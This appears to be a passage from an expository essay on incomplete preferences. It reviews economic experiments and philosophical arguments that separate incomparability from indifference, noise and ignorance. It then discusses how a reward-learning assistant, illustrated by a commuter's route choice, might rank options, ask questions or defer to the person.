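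One problem with Pareto dominance is that it doesn't distinguish between options that are equally good and options that can't be ranked. Suppose a shopper can have 3 apples and 4 oranges or 1 apple and 7 oranges. The shopper might find the bundles exactly equal or might be unable to rank them, but in both cases neither bundle dominates, because each has more of one fruit. Pareto dominance also leaves options unranked when one objective matters far more than another. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake counts as an objective, both options are undominated, though nobody would find the choice hard.

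These objections hold against dominance between raw objectives, such as the numbers of apples and oranges. A learner that infers the utilities from a person's answers is more flexible. If a shopper treats 2 apples as worth exactly 3 oranges, the learner can fit one utility, 3 × apples + 2 × oranges, which gives 17 to both bundles (3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges). If a shopper has no settled rate of exchange, it can fit two utilities, such as apples + oranges, which gives the bundles 7 and 8, and 2 × apples + oranges, which gives them 10 and 9. These utilities disagree about which bundle is better, so the pair stays unranked.

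Wang suggests a similar remedy, in which an AI agent would contain several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently and would apply the unanimity rule to them. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who trace incomparability to several permissible rankings, which they compare to members of a jury. Wang doesn't test the proposal, but the route example shows how it would work. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, a gain on one score outweighs a loss on the other whenever the gain is at least 7/3 (about 2.33) times as large.

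Suppose a new route E scores 8 on speed and 3.9 on safety. E is faster than B by 7 but less safe by 0.1, so raw dominance can't rank the two. The speed gain is 70 times the safety loss, so every weight in the range ranks E above B. A+ gains 3.5 over B in speed and loses 2.8 in safety, a ratio of only 1.25, so A+ and B stay unranked. If the differences between routes pointed in every direction equally often, raw dominance would rank 50% of pairs and the limited range would rank about 76%.

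The limited range therefore resolves the lopsided cases but still leaves some pairs unranked after a small improvement to one option. Whether two options can be ranked depends on the ratio of the gain to the loss, not on their size. Multiplying every score by ten leaves A and B unranked, so two options can be very far apart and still be incomparable. Wang, by contrast, expects the reward models to agree when the rewards differ significantly and to conflict when they are close.

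The range can represent some ties between different options. Suppose routes are also scored on cheapness, and the commuter always values a point of cheapness the same as a point of speed. Two routes that differ only by a point-for-point exchange of cheapness and speed then tie at every weight. With speed and safety alone, however, two routes can tie at two different weights only if their scores are identical. So the model can't describe a commuter who finds one exchange of speed for safety exactly fair and another incomparable.

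Wang distinguishes this proposal from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under any weighting in a range. One supposed difference, that robust methods use a continuous range and the proposal a set of exact weightings, doesn't affect how options are ranked, as with the commuter's two endpoint weights in the opening section. The other difference is that robust optimisation assumes the epistemic reading of the weightings, while Wang assumes the ontic one, with experts who are all completely certain that no exact weighting is correct.

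A learner could get evidence about which reading is right by letting people answer "incomparable", as in the four-answer model. Wang accepts that this could work in principle but doubts it is practical, because respondents would have to distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty. Most people aren't used to applying the concept, and a small group of trained experts wouldn't represent other people.

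## Tests that separate incomparability from indifference, noise and ignorance

Wang's doubts about asking people directly apply less to tests based on what people choose, postpone or pay for. Economists have designed several such tests, and most develop the same simple idea.

### A small improvement

The small-improvement test asks the commuter to compare A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B. Suppose they prefer neither A nor B, prefer A+ to A, and still prefer neither A+ nor B. Transitivity then rules out indifference between A and B (covered in the opening section). A commuter with no settled w gives these answers.

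Someone with a single utility and a fixed threshold for noticing differences can also prefer A+ to A without ranking B against either. For example, a commuter with a w of 0.47 and a threshold of 0.3 values A at 2.41, B at 2.59 and A+ at 2.75. The gap between A and A+ is large enough to notice, but B is too close to both. A second improvement, A++, distinguishes this commuter from one with no settled w. The first commuter values A++ at 3.09 and prefers it to B, while the second still doesn't rank B against A, A+ or A++.

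The second improvement doesn't help if some pairs are harder to compare than others. As an earlier section showed, a person with a single utility who finds A+ and B hard to compare can pick A+ 87% of the time, as often as an undecided person who draws a new weight for each forced choice.

### Choices from different menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed how to tell indifference from indecision using choices alone. Their criterion applies to someone who keeps every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Such a person is indifferent between x and y if they treat both the same way against every other option. They are undecided if they keep x and reject y from one menu, but keep y from another menu that also contains x.

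| Menu | Kept by a commuter with no settled w | Kept by a commuter indifferent between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+, B | A+ |

The undecided commuter keeps A when the only alternative is B, but rejects A and keeps B when A+ is also available. This is the small-improvement test again, with A+ as the improvement.

The criterion can miss incomparability if no such option is available. Suppose the only routes are A, B and C. The commuter keeps both A and B whenever they appear and always prefers either one to C, so the criterion classifies A and B as indifferent. Adding A+ changes the classification, even though the commuter's view of A and B has not changed. Even with many options, we could relabel every pair classified as indifferent as incomparable and predict the same choices.

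Menus can also influence preferences. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a third option to a pair draws people towards one of the two if the new option is clearly worse than that one but not the other. Including A might therefore lead an undecided commuter to keep only A+ from the third menu, and so look indifferent.

### Choices that vary from day to day

People usually pick one option rather than list all the acceptable ones, and their pick may change from one occasion to the next. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, adapted the criterion to such behaviour by counting x as strictly better than y only if the person always picks x when those two are the only options.

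Random choices are consistent with indifference if there is a complete ranking whose best options on each menu are exactly the ones the person sometimes picks. They are consistent with indecisiveness if the same is true of the undominated options in a ranking that may have gaps. Ok and Tserenjigmid proved that this second pattern exists exactly when two conditions hold:

- If the person sometimes picks x from a menu, they sometimes pick it from every smaller menu that contains it.
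- If x sometimes wins in a pairwise choice against each option the person ever picks from a menu containing x, they sometimes pick x from that menu too.

Indifference requires a stronger version of the second condition, in which x has to win sometimes against only one of those options.

Suppose the commuter always picks A+ over A, but tosses a coin when choosing between B and either A or A+. From a menu of all three, they pick A+ half the time and B half the time. Since they sometimes pick A over B, indifference would require them to pick A sometimes from the full menu, but they never do. Their choices are therefore consistent with indecisiveness but not with indifference.

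The criterion depends only on whether a probability is zero, so a single mistake can change the result. If the commuter picks every option at least occasionally from every menu, including A over A+, their choices become consistent with complete indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example in which someone picks x over y 99% of the time and still passes the indifference test, though a preference for x with occasional mistakes is a more natural explanation.

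They also define a test for experimentation, where a person has a complete ranking but sometimes tries a worse option. The coin-tossing commuter fails this test because their even splits would make B tie with both A and A+, yet they always choose A+ over A. The commuter who picks A+ over B 87% of the time passes, because their choices fit a ranking with A+ first and A and B tied. This commuter also passes the test for indecisiveness.

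Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that each criterion is necessary but not sufficient. They prove that every additive random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, is consistent with indecisiveness. A person with one utility and noisy choices can therefore also pass the test for indecisiveness.

### Paying to wait

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice at a small cost. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), participants compared a lottery with a sum of cash. They could commit immediately to either the lottery with slightly higher prizes or slightly more cash, or they could wait a week and choose between the original lottery and the original sum.

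In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, people choosing between a lottery and cash could take either option with a bonus or wait and lose the bonus. Someone who prefers one option should take it with the bonus, and an indifferent person should take either. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted a choice to wait as evidence that the person couldn't rank the two options, and they found that preferences were "significantly incomplete". A dissertation abstract on the same work, *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness*, adds that the measured incompleteness was stable across lotteries with different levels of risk.

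People with complete preferences may also wait if they expect their tastes or circumstances to change during the week. But someone who will be just as undecided next week has little reason to pay for the delay, so the test may detect people who expect to resolve their uncertainty and miss those whose preferences will stay incomplete.

*Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2015) gives a related criterion for someone who chooses only when one option ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu. If this person is indifferent between x and y, they choose both or neither when both are available. If they are undecided between x and y, they never choose either when both are available. An undecided commuter would choose from A and A+ but defer when offered A and B, A+ and B, or all three.

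People also postpone choices because nothing on the menu is good enough or because there is too much to consider. An experimenter can check for the first reason by offering each option alone, and for the second by adding an option that clearly beats all the others. An undecided person should then choose the added option, but someone overwhelmed by a long menu may still defer.

Gerasimou also describes a test by the economist Michael Mandler that uses exchanges instead of delays. Suppose the commuter has A+ and agrees to swap it for B, then B for A. They accept both swaps because they don't rank B against either A+ or A, but they end up with a worse route than they started with. Indifference in both swaps can't explain this, although a mistake in one of them could.

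### Letting a coin decide

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) gave participants a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. Both had the same two possible prizes. Participants could pick one or let a random device choose for them.

The key assumption is certainty independence, which means that mixing two options in the same proportion with a lottery of known odds doesn't change their ranking. If a person's preferences are complete and satisfy this assumption, letting the device choose between the bet and the lottery can't be better than getting the preferred one of the two, so the person should randomise only when indifferent. Because the odds of the lottery improve over the series, they can be indifferent at most once.

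About half the participants randomised more than once. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that mistakes, distorted perceptions of probability and intransitive indifference don't explain the pattern. But some people with complete preferences could violate certainty independence because they like to hedge against unknown odds.

Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran a second experiment to test whether people would pay a small amount to randomise, as someone who values the hedge should. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who randomised repeatedly were never willing to pay, which is consistent with incomplete preferences. About a third were always willing to pay, which is consistent with a preference for randomising. Willingness to pay has the opposite interpretation in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, where people could pay for time rather than a coin toss.

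Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let people choose the probability of getting each of two lotteries, and many chose to randomise over a wide range of prizes. They point out that complete preferences violating the independence axiom could produce the same behaviour. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, address this problem with a mechanism that identifies which choices are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences. Many of the choices that conflicted with standard expected utility were also inconsistent with these broader classes. They conclude that people randomise because of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

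### Letting people say they can't rank two options

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people to compare pairs of gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another amount if it wasn't. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them.

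To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then paid some participants according to a choice predicted from that estimate. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so a person who guessed instead of answering "don't know" could end up with a gamble they didn't want.

In all, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked a pair. These participants gave that answer for an average of 3.3 of 50 pairs, and it made up about 3% of all answers. Participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles that people couldn't rank were also further apart than those they ranked equally. For one of the two reference gambles, the average distance between the payoffs was 9.2 for unranked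 pairs and 6.0 for tied ones.

Nielsen and Rigotti also checked what happened when one gamble in an unranked pair was replaced by another that paid more in both cases. When people then had a strict preference, they preferred the improved gamble to the reference gamble 87% of the time. The figure was 90% for pairs people had ranked equally, so this check doesn't separate incomparability from indifference. The small-improvement test would instead count how often a pair stayed unranked after the improvement.

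#### Which kind of ignorance?

People might be unable to rank two gambles because they don't know how likely the word is to be a verb. Of those unsure of their estimate of this probability, 43% reported at least one unranked pair, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The researchers then told about 300 new participants the exact probability of winning each prize, and 37% of them reported at least one unranked pair, almost the same share as before. Uncertainty about the odds therefore explains little of the result.

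Missing information about the options themselves had a much larger effect. In another version, 200 people compared some gambles with hidden payoffs. When two gambles shared one payoff but had different hidden ones, 36% said they didn't know how they ranked the two. In this version, 76% gave that answer at least once. People therefore give the same answer when they find options incomparable and when they lack facts about them.

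It may also cover people's ignorance of their own preferences. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants why they had given the answer, allowing them to select several reasons, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. Someone who has a preference but can't identify it could give the first reason.

#### Reversals under forced choice

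The same people compared every pair again without the option to declare a tie or say they didn't know. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had given when those options were available, and 95% of them reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal further gaps in people's preferences, including some that people are unaware of.

The 95% figure is weak evidence for this. If someone with complete preferences answers 45 questions twice, and mistakes give each question a 7% chance of conflicting answers, the chance of at least one reversal is 96%. Reversals were most common for the pairs that other people said they couldn't rank, which is more informative. Mistakes that were equally likely on every pair would not produce this pattern, but a single utility would if people made more mistakes on difficult comparisons.

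### Forced and free choice side by side

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose. Their participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could pay a small fee to defer the choice. About a third of the second group deferred at least once.

Of the people who had to choose, 57% made choices that fitted a single ranking, with no reversals or cycles, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the researchers corrected for how often random choices would pass the test, the difference fell from 14 percentage points to 4.

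Participants also completed a questionnaire about how indecisive they were in general. When they had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the least indecisive third. When they could defer, the figures were 78% and 72%, a difference that was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if preferences were incomplete, but people with a single utility function may also defer to avoid comparisons they find difficult.

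The study's two rounds help test whether participants deferred out of ignorance. Participants could try the headsets before their final choice in the first round but received no new information in the second. They deferred on an average of 3.8 menus in the first round and 4.8 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deferral therefore doesn't seem to depend on the promise of more information. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the fee was £1 in the first round and 50p in the second.

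#### Which model fits each person best?

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined forced and free choice with the option to select several items. Each participant saw 50 menus of two to four items, each a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. Participants in the free-choice group could also defer. They started with £2.40 and kept £2.10 if they had deferred on the menu that determined their payment, or £1.20 if they had chosen from that menu and later changed their mind.

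Gerasimou compared each person's decisions with three models:

- Utility maximisation: the person has a complete ranking and selects the best items.
- Undominated choice: the person may have gaps and selects everything that no other item beats.
- Dominant choice: the person may have gaps and selects an item only if it ranks at least as high as everything else, and otherwise defers.

A model's score was the number of the 50 decisions that would have to change for the model to explain them all, with partial credit for overlapping selections. A score of five or less counted as a good fit. Simulated people who chose at random never scored below 13.

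| Group | Utility maximisation | Undominated choice | Dominant choice | No good fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (138 people) | 44% | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Free choice (135 people) | 22% | 5% | 27% | 45% |
| Both groups | 33% | 8% | 14% | 45% |

Incomplete preferences gave the best explanation for 22% of participants, with ties between models counted in favour of utility maximisation. The share of people who fitted a complete ranking was half as large when they could defer as when they had to choose, which suggests that forced choice hides some gaps in preferences. However, the two groups took part at different times, so they may have differed in other ways.

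People deferred on 12% of two-item menus but only 4% of four-item menus, which is some evidence against the idea that they deferred because they had too many options.

Bouacida also let people select several options, but found that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of their choices than the standard model did. Indifference was widespread, and a model with complete preferences that let choices vary with the menu explained 96% of the observed choices. These results fit the general pattern that indifference is common and that incomparability depends strongly on what people are comparing and how they can respond.

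### A commuter who doesn't know their own preference

All these tests have trouble telling incomparability from ignorance of one's own preferences. A commuter may have one true w but know only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If asked which comparisons they are sure about, this commuter ranks A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both. The unanimity rule describes what this commuter knows about their preferences exactly as it describes the preferences of someone with no settled w.

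The two may still act differently when they have to choose. Suppose the unsure commuter thinks every w from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely and maximises expected utility. The average w is 0.5, so A+ has an expected utility of 2.85 and B has 2.5. This commuter always takes A+, despite not being sure it is better.

If they choose between A and B today, they expect 2.5 either way. If they will learn w by next week, they expect 2.8 from waiting, because they can then pick the better route. They should therefore give up as much as 0.3 to postpone the choice, but nothing if they will learn nothing by waiting.

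| Test | Indifferent between A and B | No settled w | One w, but unsure what it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that A+ is better than B? | Yes | No | No |
| Forced to choose between A+ and B | A+ | Either | A+, if they maximise expected utility |
| Pay to postpone choosing between A and B? | No | No clear prediction | Yes, if they expect to learn w |
| After learning everything relevant | A+ still beats B | A+ and B may remain unranked | Ranks A+ and B |

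An experimenter could therefore vary how much people expect to learn before they make their final choice. If deferral disappears when there is nothing to learn, ignorance is the better explanation. If it continues, the person may have a real gap in their preferences. But they may also dislike making decisions, or be unable to assign probabilities to their own possible preferences, which would leave them with no average w to guide their choice.

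Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a similar distinction that Amartya Sen drew in 1997. Sen called incompleteness "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. They accept that deferral alone isn't enough to tell which kind a person has.

### Are the gaps real?

Philosophers have debated for decades how to explain small-improvement cases. They usually ask whether one option is better than another, rather than whether a particular person prefers it.

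Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are neither better than each other nor equally good. A career in law and a career as a clarinettist may be an example. Slightly improving the legal career needn't make it better than the musical one, as it would if the two had been equally good. For Raz, there is no correct ranking that we have failed to discover, and reason permits either choice.

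Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she proposed a fourth relation, parity. Two very different artists might be on a par in creativity, although neither is more creative and they aren't exactly equal.

The best reply to the claim that apparent incomparability is only ignorance is Chang's example of coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better to them. They may also judge that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to say what this person could be missing, since nobody is in a better position to know how the drinks taste to them.

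A sceptic can answer that someone may fail to find the more fragrant tea better without knowing that it isn't better. The argument requires that knowledge, and people may judge fine differences in their own experience less reliably than Chang's example assumes.

#### Vague boundaries

John Broome offered a different explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). There may be no definite answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

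Broome's argument uses a long line of churches, arranged from most to least impressive. Those at the top are more impressive than Stonehenge, and those at the bottom are less impressive. There would be a real gap if, for some churches in the middle, it were simply false that either the church or Stonehenge is more impressive.

It seems implausible that one tiny change in a church would mark exactly where the gap begins. But if the boundary is vague, then for some churches just above it, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive and neither true nor false that the church is. Broome thinks this combination is impossible, because if one of the two has no claim to be more impressive and the other has some claim, the other must be more impressive. A real gap would therefore need sharp boundaries. Since these are implausible, Broome concludes that the whole middle region is vague.

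Critics such as Erik Carlson deny that a church with some claim to being more impressive than Stonehenge must be more impressive. They think it might only come close. Someone who believes in real incomparability can then accept that its boundaries are vague.

For the commuter, Broome's view would mean that each w from 0.3 to 0.7 is an acceptable way of making "better route" precise. Each one ranks A+ and B, but not all in the same order. The set of utilities and the unranked pairs are the same as if the gap were real.

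#### The case for comparability

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject incomparability altogether in *The Case for Comparability* (2023). They argue that if each of two things can be compared with itself in some respect, one must be at least as good as the other in that respect. They make the same claim about "taller", "happier" and every other comparative.

Their strongest argument is that we need this principle to explain inferences that seem obviously valid. For example, if one route is good and another isn't, the first must be better. Now suppose that B is incomparable with both A and A+, and that A+ is good but A isn't. Then B must be better than A if B is good, and worse than A+ if it isn't, so B is comparable with one of them after all.

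A defender of gaps could reject the inference for words such as "good" that combine several standards, but would then have to explain why the inference seems so compelling. Dorr and colleagues have to explain why small improvements so often fail to settle a comparison, and they attribute this to vagueness.

Even if they are right about "better", some people's preferences may still be incomplete. One of two routes could be better for a commuter who has never formed a preference between them. A person could also have a firm preference between two careers that Raz considers incomparable. For a reward learner that infers what people prefer, whether those preferences are complete is therefore a psychological question that the debate about value doesn't fully answer.

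### What evidence could decide between them

If a commuter's preferences have gaps only because the commuter is ignorant, those gaps should close once they have all the relevant information and time to reflect. The commuter should also arrive at the same weight w regardless of the order in which they consider the facts. If there was no w to find, reflection might leave the gap open, or the commuter might adopt a weight that could depend on which route they thought about first.

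Experiments so far cover only short periods. Gerasimou compared the first and second halves of each person's 50 decisions. In the free-choice group, 17 of the 74 people with a good overall fit moved from a model with gaps to a complete ranking, while 8 moved the other way. Some people may therefore have discovered or formed their preferences during the session, but the results don't show which. The best-fitting model may also have changed because each half had only 25 decisions.

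In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) repeated 15 menus of lotteries without feedback to test whether people become more consistent with practice or were indifferent between some options all along. A similar experiment on incomparability would need to let people say they are undecided and retest them after weeks rather than minutes.

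If a gap persists after a person has learned more and reflected, that is evidence against ordinary ignorance, but not against vagueness. More facts about a man's hair don't settle whether he is bald if he is a borderline case. Some philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, in which case ignorance could remain after any amount of information and reflection.

To look for vagueness, an experimenter could improve A in many small steps and ask the commuter to compare each version with B. A real gap with sharp edges would make the answers change suddenly from "neither" to a preference for the improved route, while vagueness would leave the commuter unsure which answer to give over a range of versions. But random mistakes would also blur a sharp edge, and a real gap may have vague edges if Broome's critics are right.

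Chang also suggests that it seems acceptable to settle a merely vague case by deciding arbitrarily how to use the word, while tossing a coin to choose between two careers seems to leave something important unresolved. This may show that people experience the two cases differently, but a sceptic could say that the coin toss feels wrong because a mistake about a career would have serious consequences.

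### What a dataset would need to record

Most reward-learning datasets contain one forced choice per comparison, often from many different people. None of the tests above can establish from such data that an individual has a gap. The dataset would need more information about each person and each question:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which person gave each answer | Disagreement between people can look like one person's indecision |
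| Every option on the menu, and every option the person would accept | Eliaz and Ok's criterion depends on what people reject as well as what they keep |
| Separate answers for "equal", "can't rank" and "don't know enough" | A single "tie" or "unsure" label combines different states of mind |
| Whether the person could defer, and at what cost | Forced choices can hide gaps, and free deferral may only show a wish to avoid effort |
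| At least two clear improvements to the same option | One improvement can't exclude a fixed threshold |
| Repeated answers to the same question | Mistakes and random choices don't show up in a single answer |
| What the person knew, and their answers after learning more | Ignorance predicts that gaps will close |

The four-answer feedback in the previous section would supply part of this, but it has no separate answer for people who don't know enough. The dataset should also include some questions with known answers. Asking people to compare identical options shows whether they use "equal" correctly, and offering an option alone shows whether they find it acceptable at all.

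The number of repetitions matters because the random-choice criterion depends on whether a person ever picks an option. A commuter who picks A+ over B 87% of the time has a 25% chance of picking it ten times in a row, which would look like a strict preference. With 20 repetitions, the chance falls to 6%. The repetitions should be spread out, since people who remember an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent.

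For the language-model comparisons discussed earlier, a clear improvement could be the same answer with one factual error corrected. An annotator would compare the original with the corrected version, then compare each with a very different answer. If they can't rank either version against the different answer, the dataset should record whether they had checked the facts, and they should compare the pairs again after checking them.

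## What a learner should do with a set of rewards

A learner often has to act before anyone has collected data like this. Suppose a navigation assistant has narrowed w only to between 0.3 and 0.7 and must send the commuter along A+ or B. If the commuter has a single w, one route is better for them and the assistant has to guess which. If the commuter has no settled w, there is no right answer, so the assistant needs another way to decide.

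### Guessing at one true w

On the epistemic reading, the assistant can use one of three standard rules, picking the route with the highest average utility, the highest worst-case utility, or the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far the chosen route's utility falls short of that of the best route available. The averages below treat every w in the range as equally likely.

| Route | Average utility | Worst case | Largest regret |
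|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.91 |
| B | 2.50 | 1.90 | 1.61 |

All three rules pick A+, but adding another route can make them disagree. Suppose route D is also open and scores 2.2 on both speed and safety. Its utility is 2.2 for every w, so the worst-case rule picks D over A+ by 0.01, while the other two rules still pick A+.

The worst-case and regret rules can also favour a random choice. If the assistant takes A+ with probability 0.476 and B otherwise, the commuter's expected utility is 2.67 for every w, well above the worst case for either route. Taking A+ with probability 0.64 cuts the largest regret from 0.91 to 0.58. An assistant that maximises average utility cannot do better by choosing at random.

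These rules need more information than the unanimity rule does, because they compare the sizes of different utilities. So far the weights on speed and safety have added up to 1. The assistant could instead fix the value of a point of speed at 1 by dividing each utility by w, or fix the value of a point of safety at 1 by dividing by 1 − w. Neither change affects which route is better at any given w, but both can change the assistant's choice:

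| Scale | Average (A+, B) | Worst case (A+, B) | Largest regret (A+, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 2.85, 2.50 | 2.19, 1.90 | 0.91, 1.61 |
| A point of speed is worth 1 | 5.84, 5.47 | 5.01, 2.71 | 3.03, 2.30 |
| A point of safety is worth 1 | 6.23, 5.12 | 3.13, 4.43 | 1.30, 5.37 |

The regret rule switches to B on the second scale, and the worst-case rule switches to B on the third. Averaging selects A+ on all three, but that choice depends on the prior. Under the earlier section's prior that is uniform over (1 − w)/w, the two routes have almost the same average, about 2.67.

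Scale matters even more for a full feasible set, which contains every positive multiple of each of its rewards, so regret can grow without limit. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli point out that the regret rule therefore needs a bounded part of the set, and that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces. The rule is also hard to compute in general, because regret is a convex function of the reward, and maximizing a convex function over a large set can be very slow. With a single weight it is easy, because the maximum is always at one end of the weight's range.

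Averaging is simpler. Lazzati and Metelli show that, because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, minimising average regret over the set is the same as planning with one averaged reward. For the commuter, that is the utility at w = 0.5. The plan can still go wrong in a new environment. They tested their centroid reward on a grid where each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, and the resulting policy mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions. If the expert had pressed "right" to reach something on the right, repeating that action would now move the agent away from it.

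#### What an answer is worth

The assistant could also ask about w. If it knew w, it would take B when w is below 0.444 and A+ otherwise, for an average utility of 3.01. That is about 0.16 more than the best choice it can make without knowing w. A truthful answer to "Do you prefer A+ to B?" would give the same gain, so the assistant doesn't need the exact value.

For a choice between A and B, the same knowledge is worth the 0.3 found in the previous section, because the assistant has no better guess to start from. For A+ and A it is worth nothing, since no answer would change the choice. If interrupting the commuter carries a penalty of 0.2, the assistant should ask about A and B but take A+ over B without asking. If the commuter faces the same choice every morning, the assistant can reuse one answer each day, so the answer's total value soon exceeds the penalty, whether the choice is between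 A and B or between A+ and B.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Lazzati and Metelli extend the regret rule to other uses of a reward. Each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison, rules out some rewards. The analyst then specifies an application, meaning a set of possible outputs and the loss from each output under each reward. The robust output has the smallest worst-case loss over the remaining rewards. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application.

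The same set can be harmless for one application and harmful for another. If the commuter has to choose among A, A+ and C, the assistant can take A+ and lose nothing at any w in the range. If the choice is between A+ and B, taking A+ may lose up to 0.91. If the task is to estimate how much better A+ is than B, the true difference lies between −0.91 and 1.61, so the robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.35, which is wrong by at most 1.26.

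An earlier framework by Joar Skalse and colleagues treats ambiguity as harmless only if every reward in the set leads to the same output. Lazzati and Metelli compare the two frameworks with an example in which two rewards remain. The first gives 1 to action a₁ and 0 to a₂, and the second gives 0.9 to a₁ and 1 to a₂ (they write the gap of 0.1 as Δ). The rewards disagree about the best action, so the earlier framework does not treat the ambiguity as harmless, but always choosing a₁ loses at most 0.1 under either reward. The best mixture takes a₁ about 91% of the time and loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture would improve on always choosing a₁, but it would lose 0.5 under the first reward.

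The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It solves two convex problems to find the smallest and largest differences that fit the feedback, and returns the midpoint. In a small experiment, a simulated person assigned values to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference between always steering right and always steering left could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward from the set would have had a worst-case error of 1.64.

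The interval includes zero, so the unanimity rule leaves the two policies unranked, but anyone who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would think Alice slightly preferred to steer right. A robust output can also be one that the learner knows is false. For example, if only w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 remain possible, 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error.

Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over the set. Earlier work assumed one. Ramachandran and Amir minimised the expected loss, and in 2020 Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik generalised this with risk measures, which can give more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure averages only the worst cases. Over the worst fifth of each route's range, A+ averages 2.32 and B averages 2.02.

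### When there is no w to find

On the ontic reading, the assistant should still never take A or C when A+ is available, because A+ is better at every weight the commuter accepts. But A+ and B are both acceptable, and the commuter's preferences give no reason to choose one over the other.

Averaging does supply a reason, but it relies on a trade-off that the assistant's designer chose, perhaps without noticing, and that the commuter has not made. An assistant that plans with w = 0.5 treats a point of speed as worth a point of safety, so every morning it gives up 2.8 points of safety for 3.5 points of speed. The commuter has no complaint on any single morning, since A+ was acceptable. But a weight of 0.4 would have been equally acceptable and would have sent them along B every time.

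The worst-case and regret rules have the same problem. They protect against the true w being at an unfavorable end of the range, but here no value in the range is the true one. An assistant could still use any of these rules to break ties, but it shouldn't report the result as the commuter's preference.

The question "Which weight is yours?" has no answer for this commuter, so the value of 0.16 disappears. The assistant may still have a reason to ask "Which would you like today?", because the commuter may want to decide themselves. Their answer then settles that day's choice without revealing an existing preference.

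### Letting the person decide

Benavoli and colleagues study this kind of deference with an assistance game based on one that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The assistant proposes a new action to replace the status quo, and it can act, do nothing or defer. It aims only to give the person the best outcome, which it estimates from their past choices.

Suppose the commuter usually takes route B and the assistant proposes A+. If the commuter has one w and knows it, letting them decide gives an average utility of 3.01, compared with 2.85 for taking A+ and 2.5 for staying with B. The gain from deferring is the value of the information that the commuter has and the assistant lacks. A person who has one utility and makes no mistakes always picks the better option, so deferring to them is never worse than choosing for them.

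Deferring helps less if the commuter makes mistakes. If the commuter picks the worse route with the same probability at every w, deferring is better than taking A+ as long as that probability is below about 24%. As noted earlier, an assistant that is certain of a person's utility never gains by deferring to them if they are error-prone. Simulations by Benavoli and colleagues support this. In 1,000 games with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred.

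#### Payoffs with several utilities

When the person has several utilities, each outcome has a list of payoffs, and one action is better than another only if it Pareto-dominates it. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better. They conclude that no other action dominates deferring to a rational person, whether or not the assistant is certain of the person's utilities. If the person makes errors and the assistant is uncertain, whether another action dominates deferring depends on the case. If the person makes errors and the assistant is certain, deferring is worse whenever one of the two options dominates the other. When neither dominates, a random mix of the two is not worse than either.

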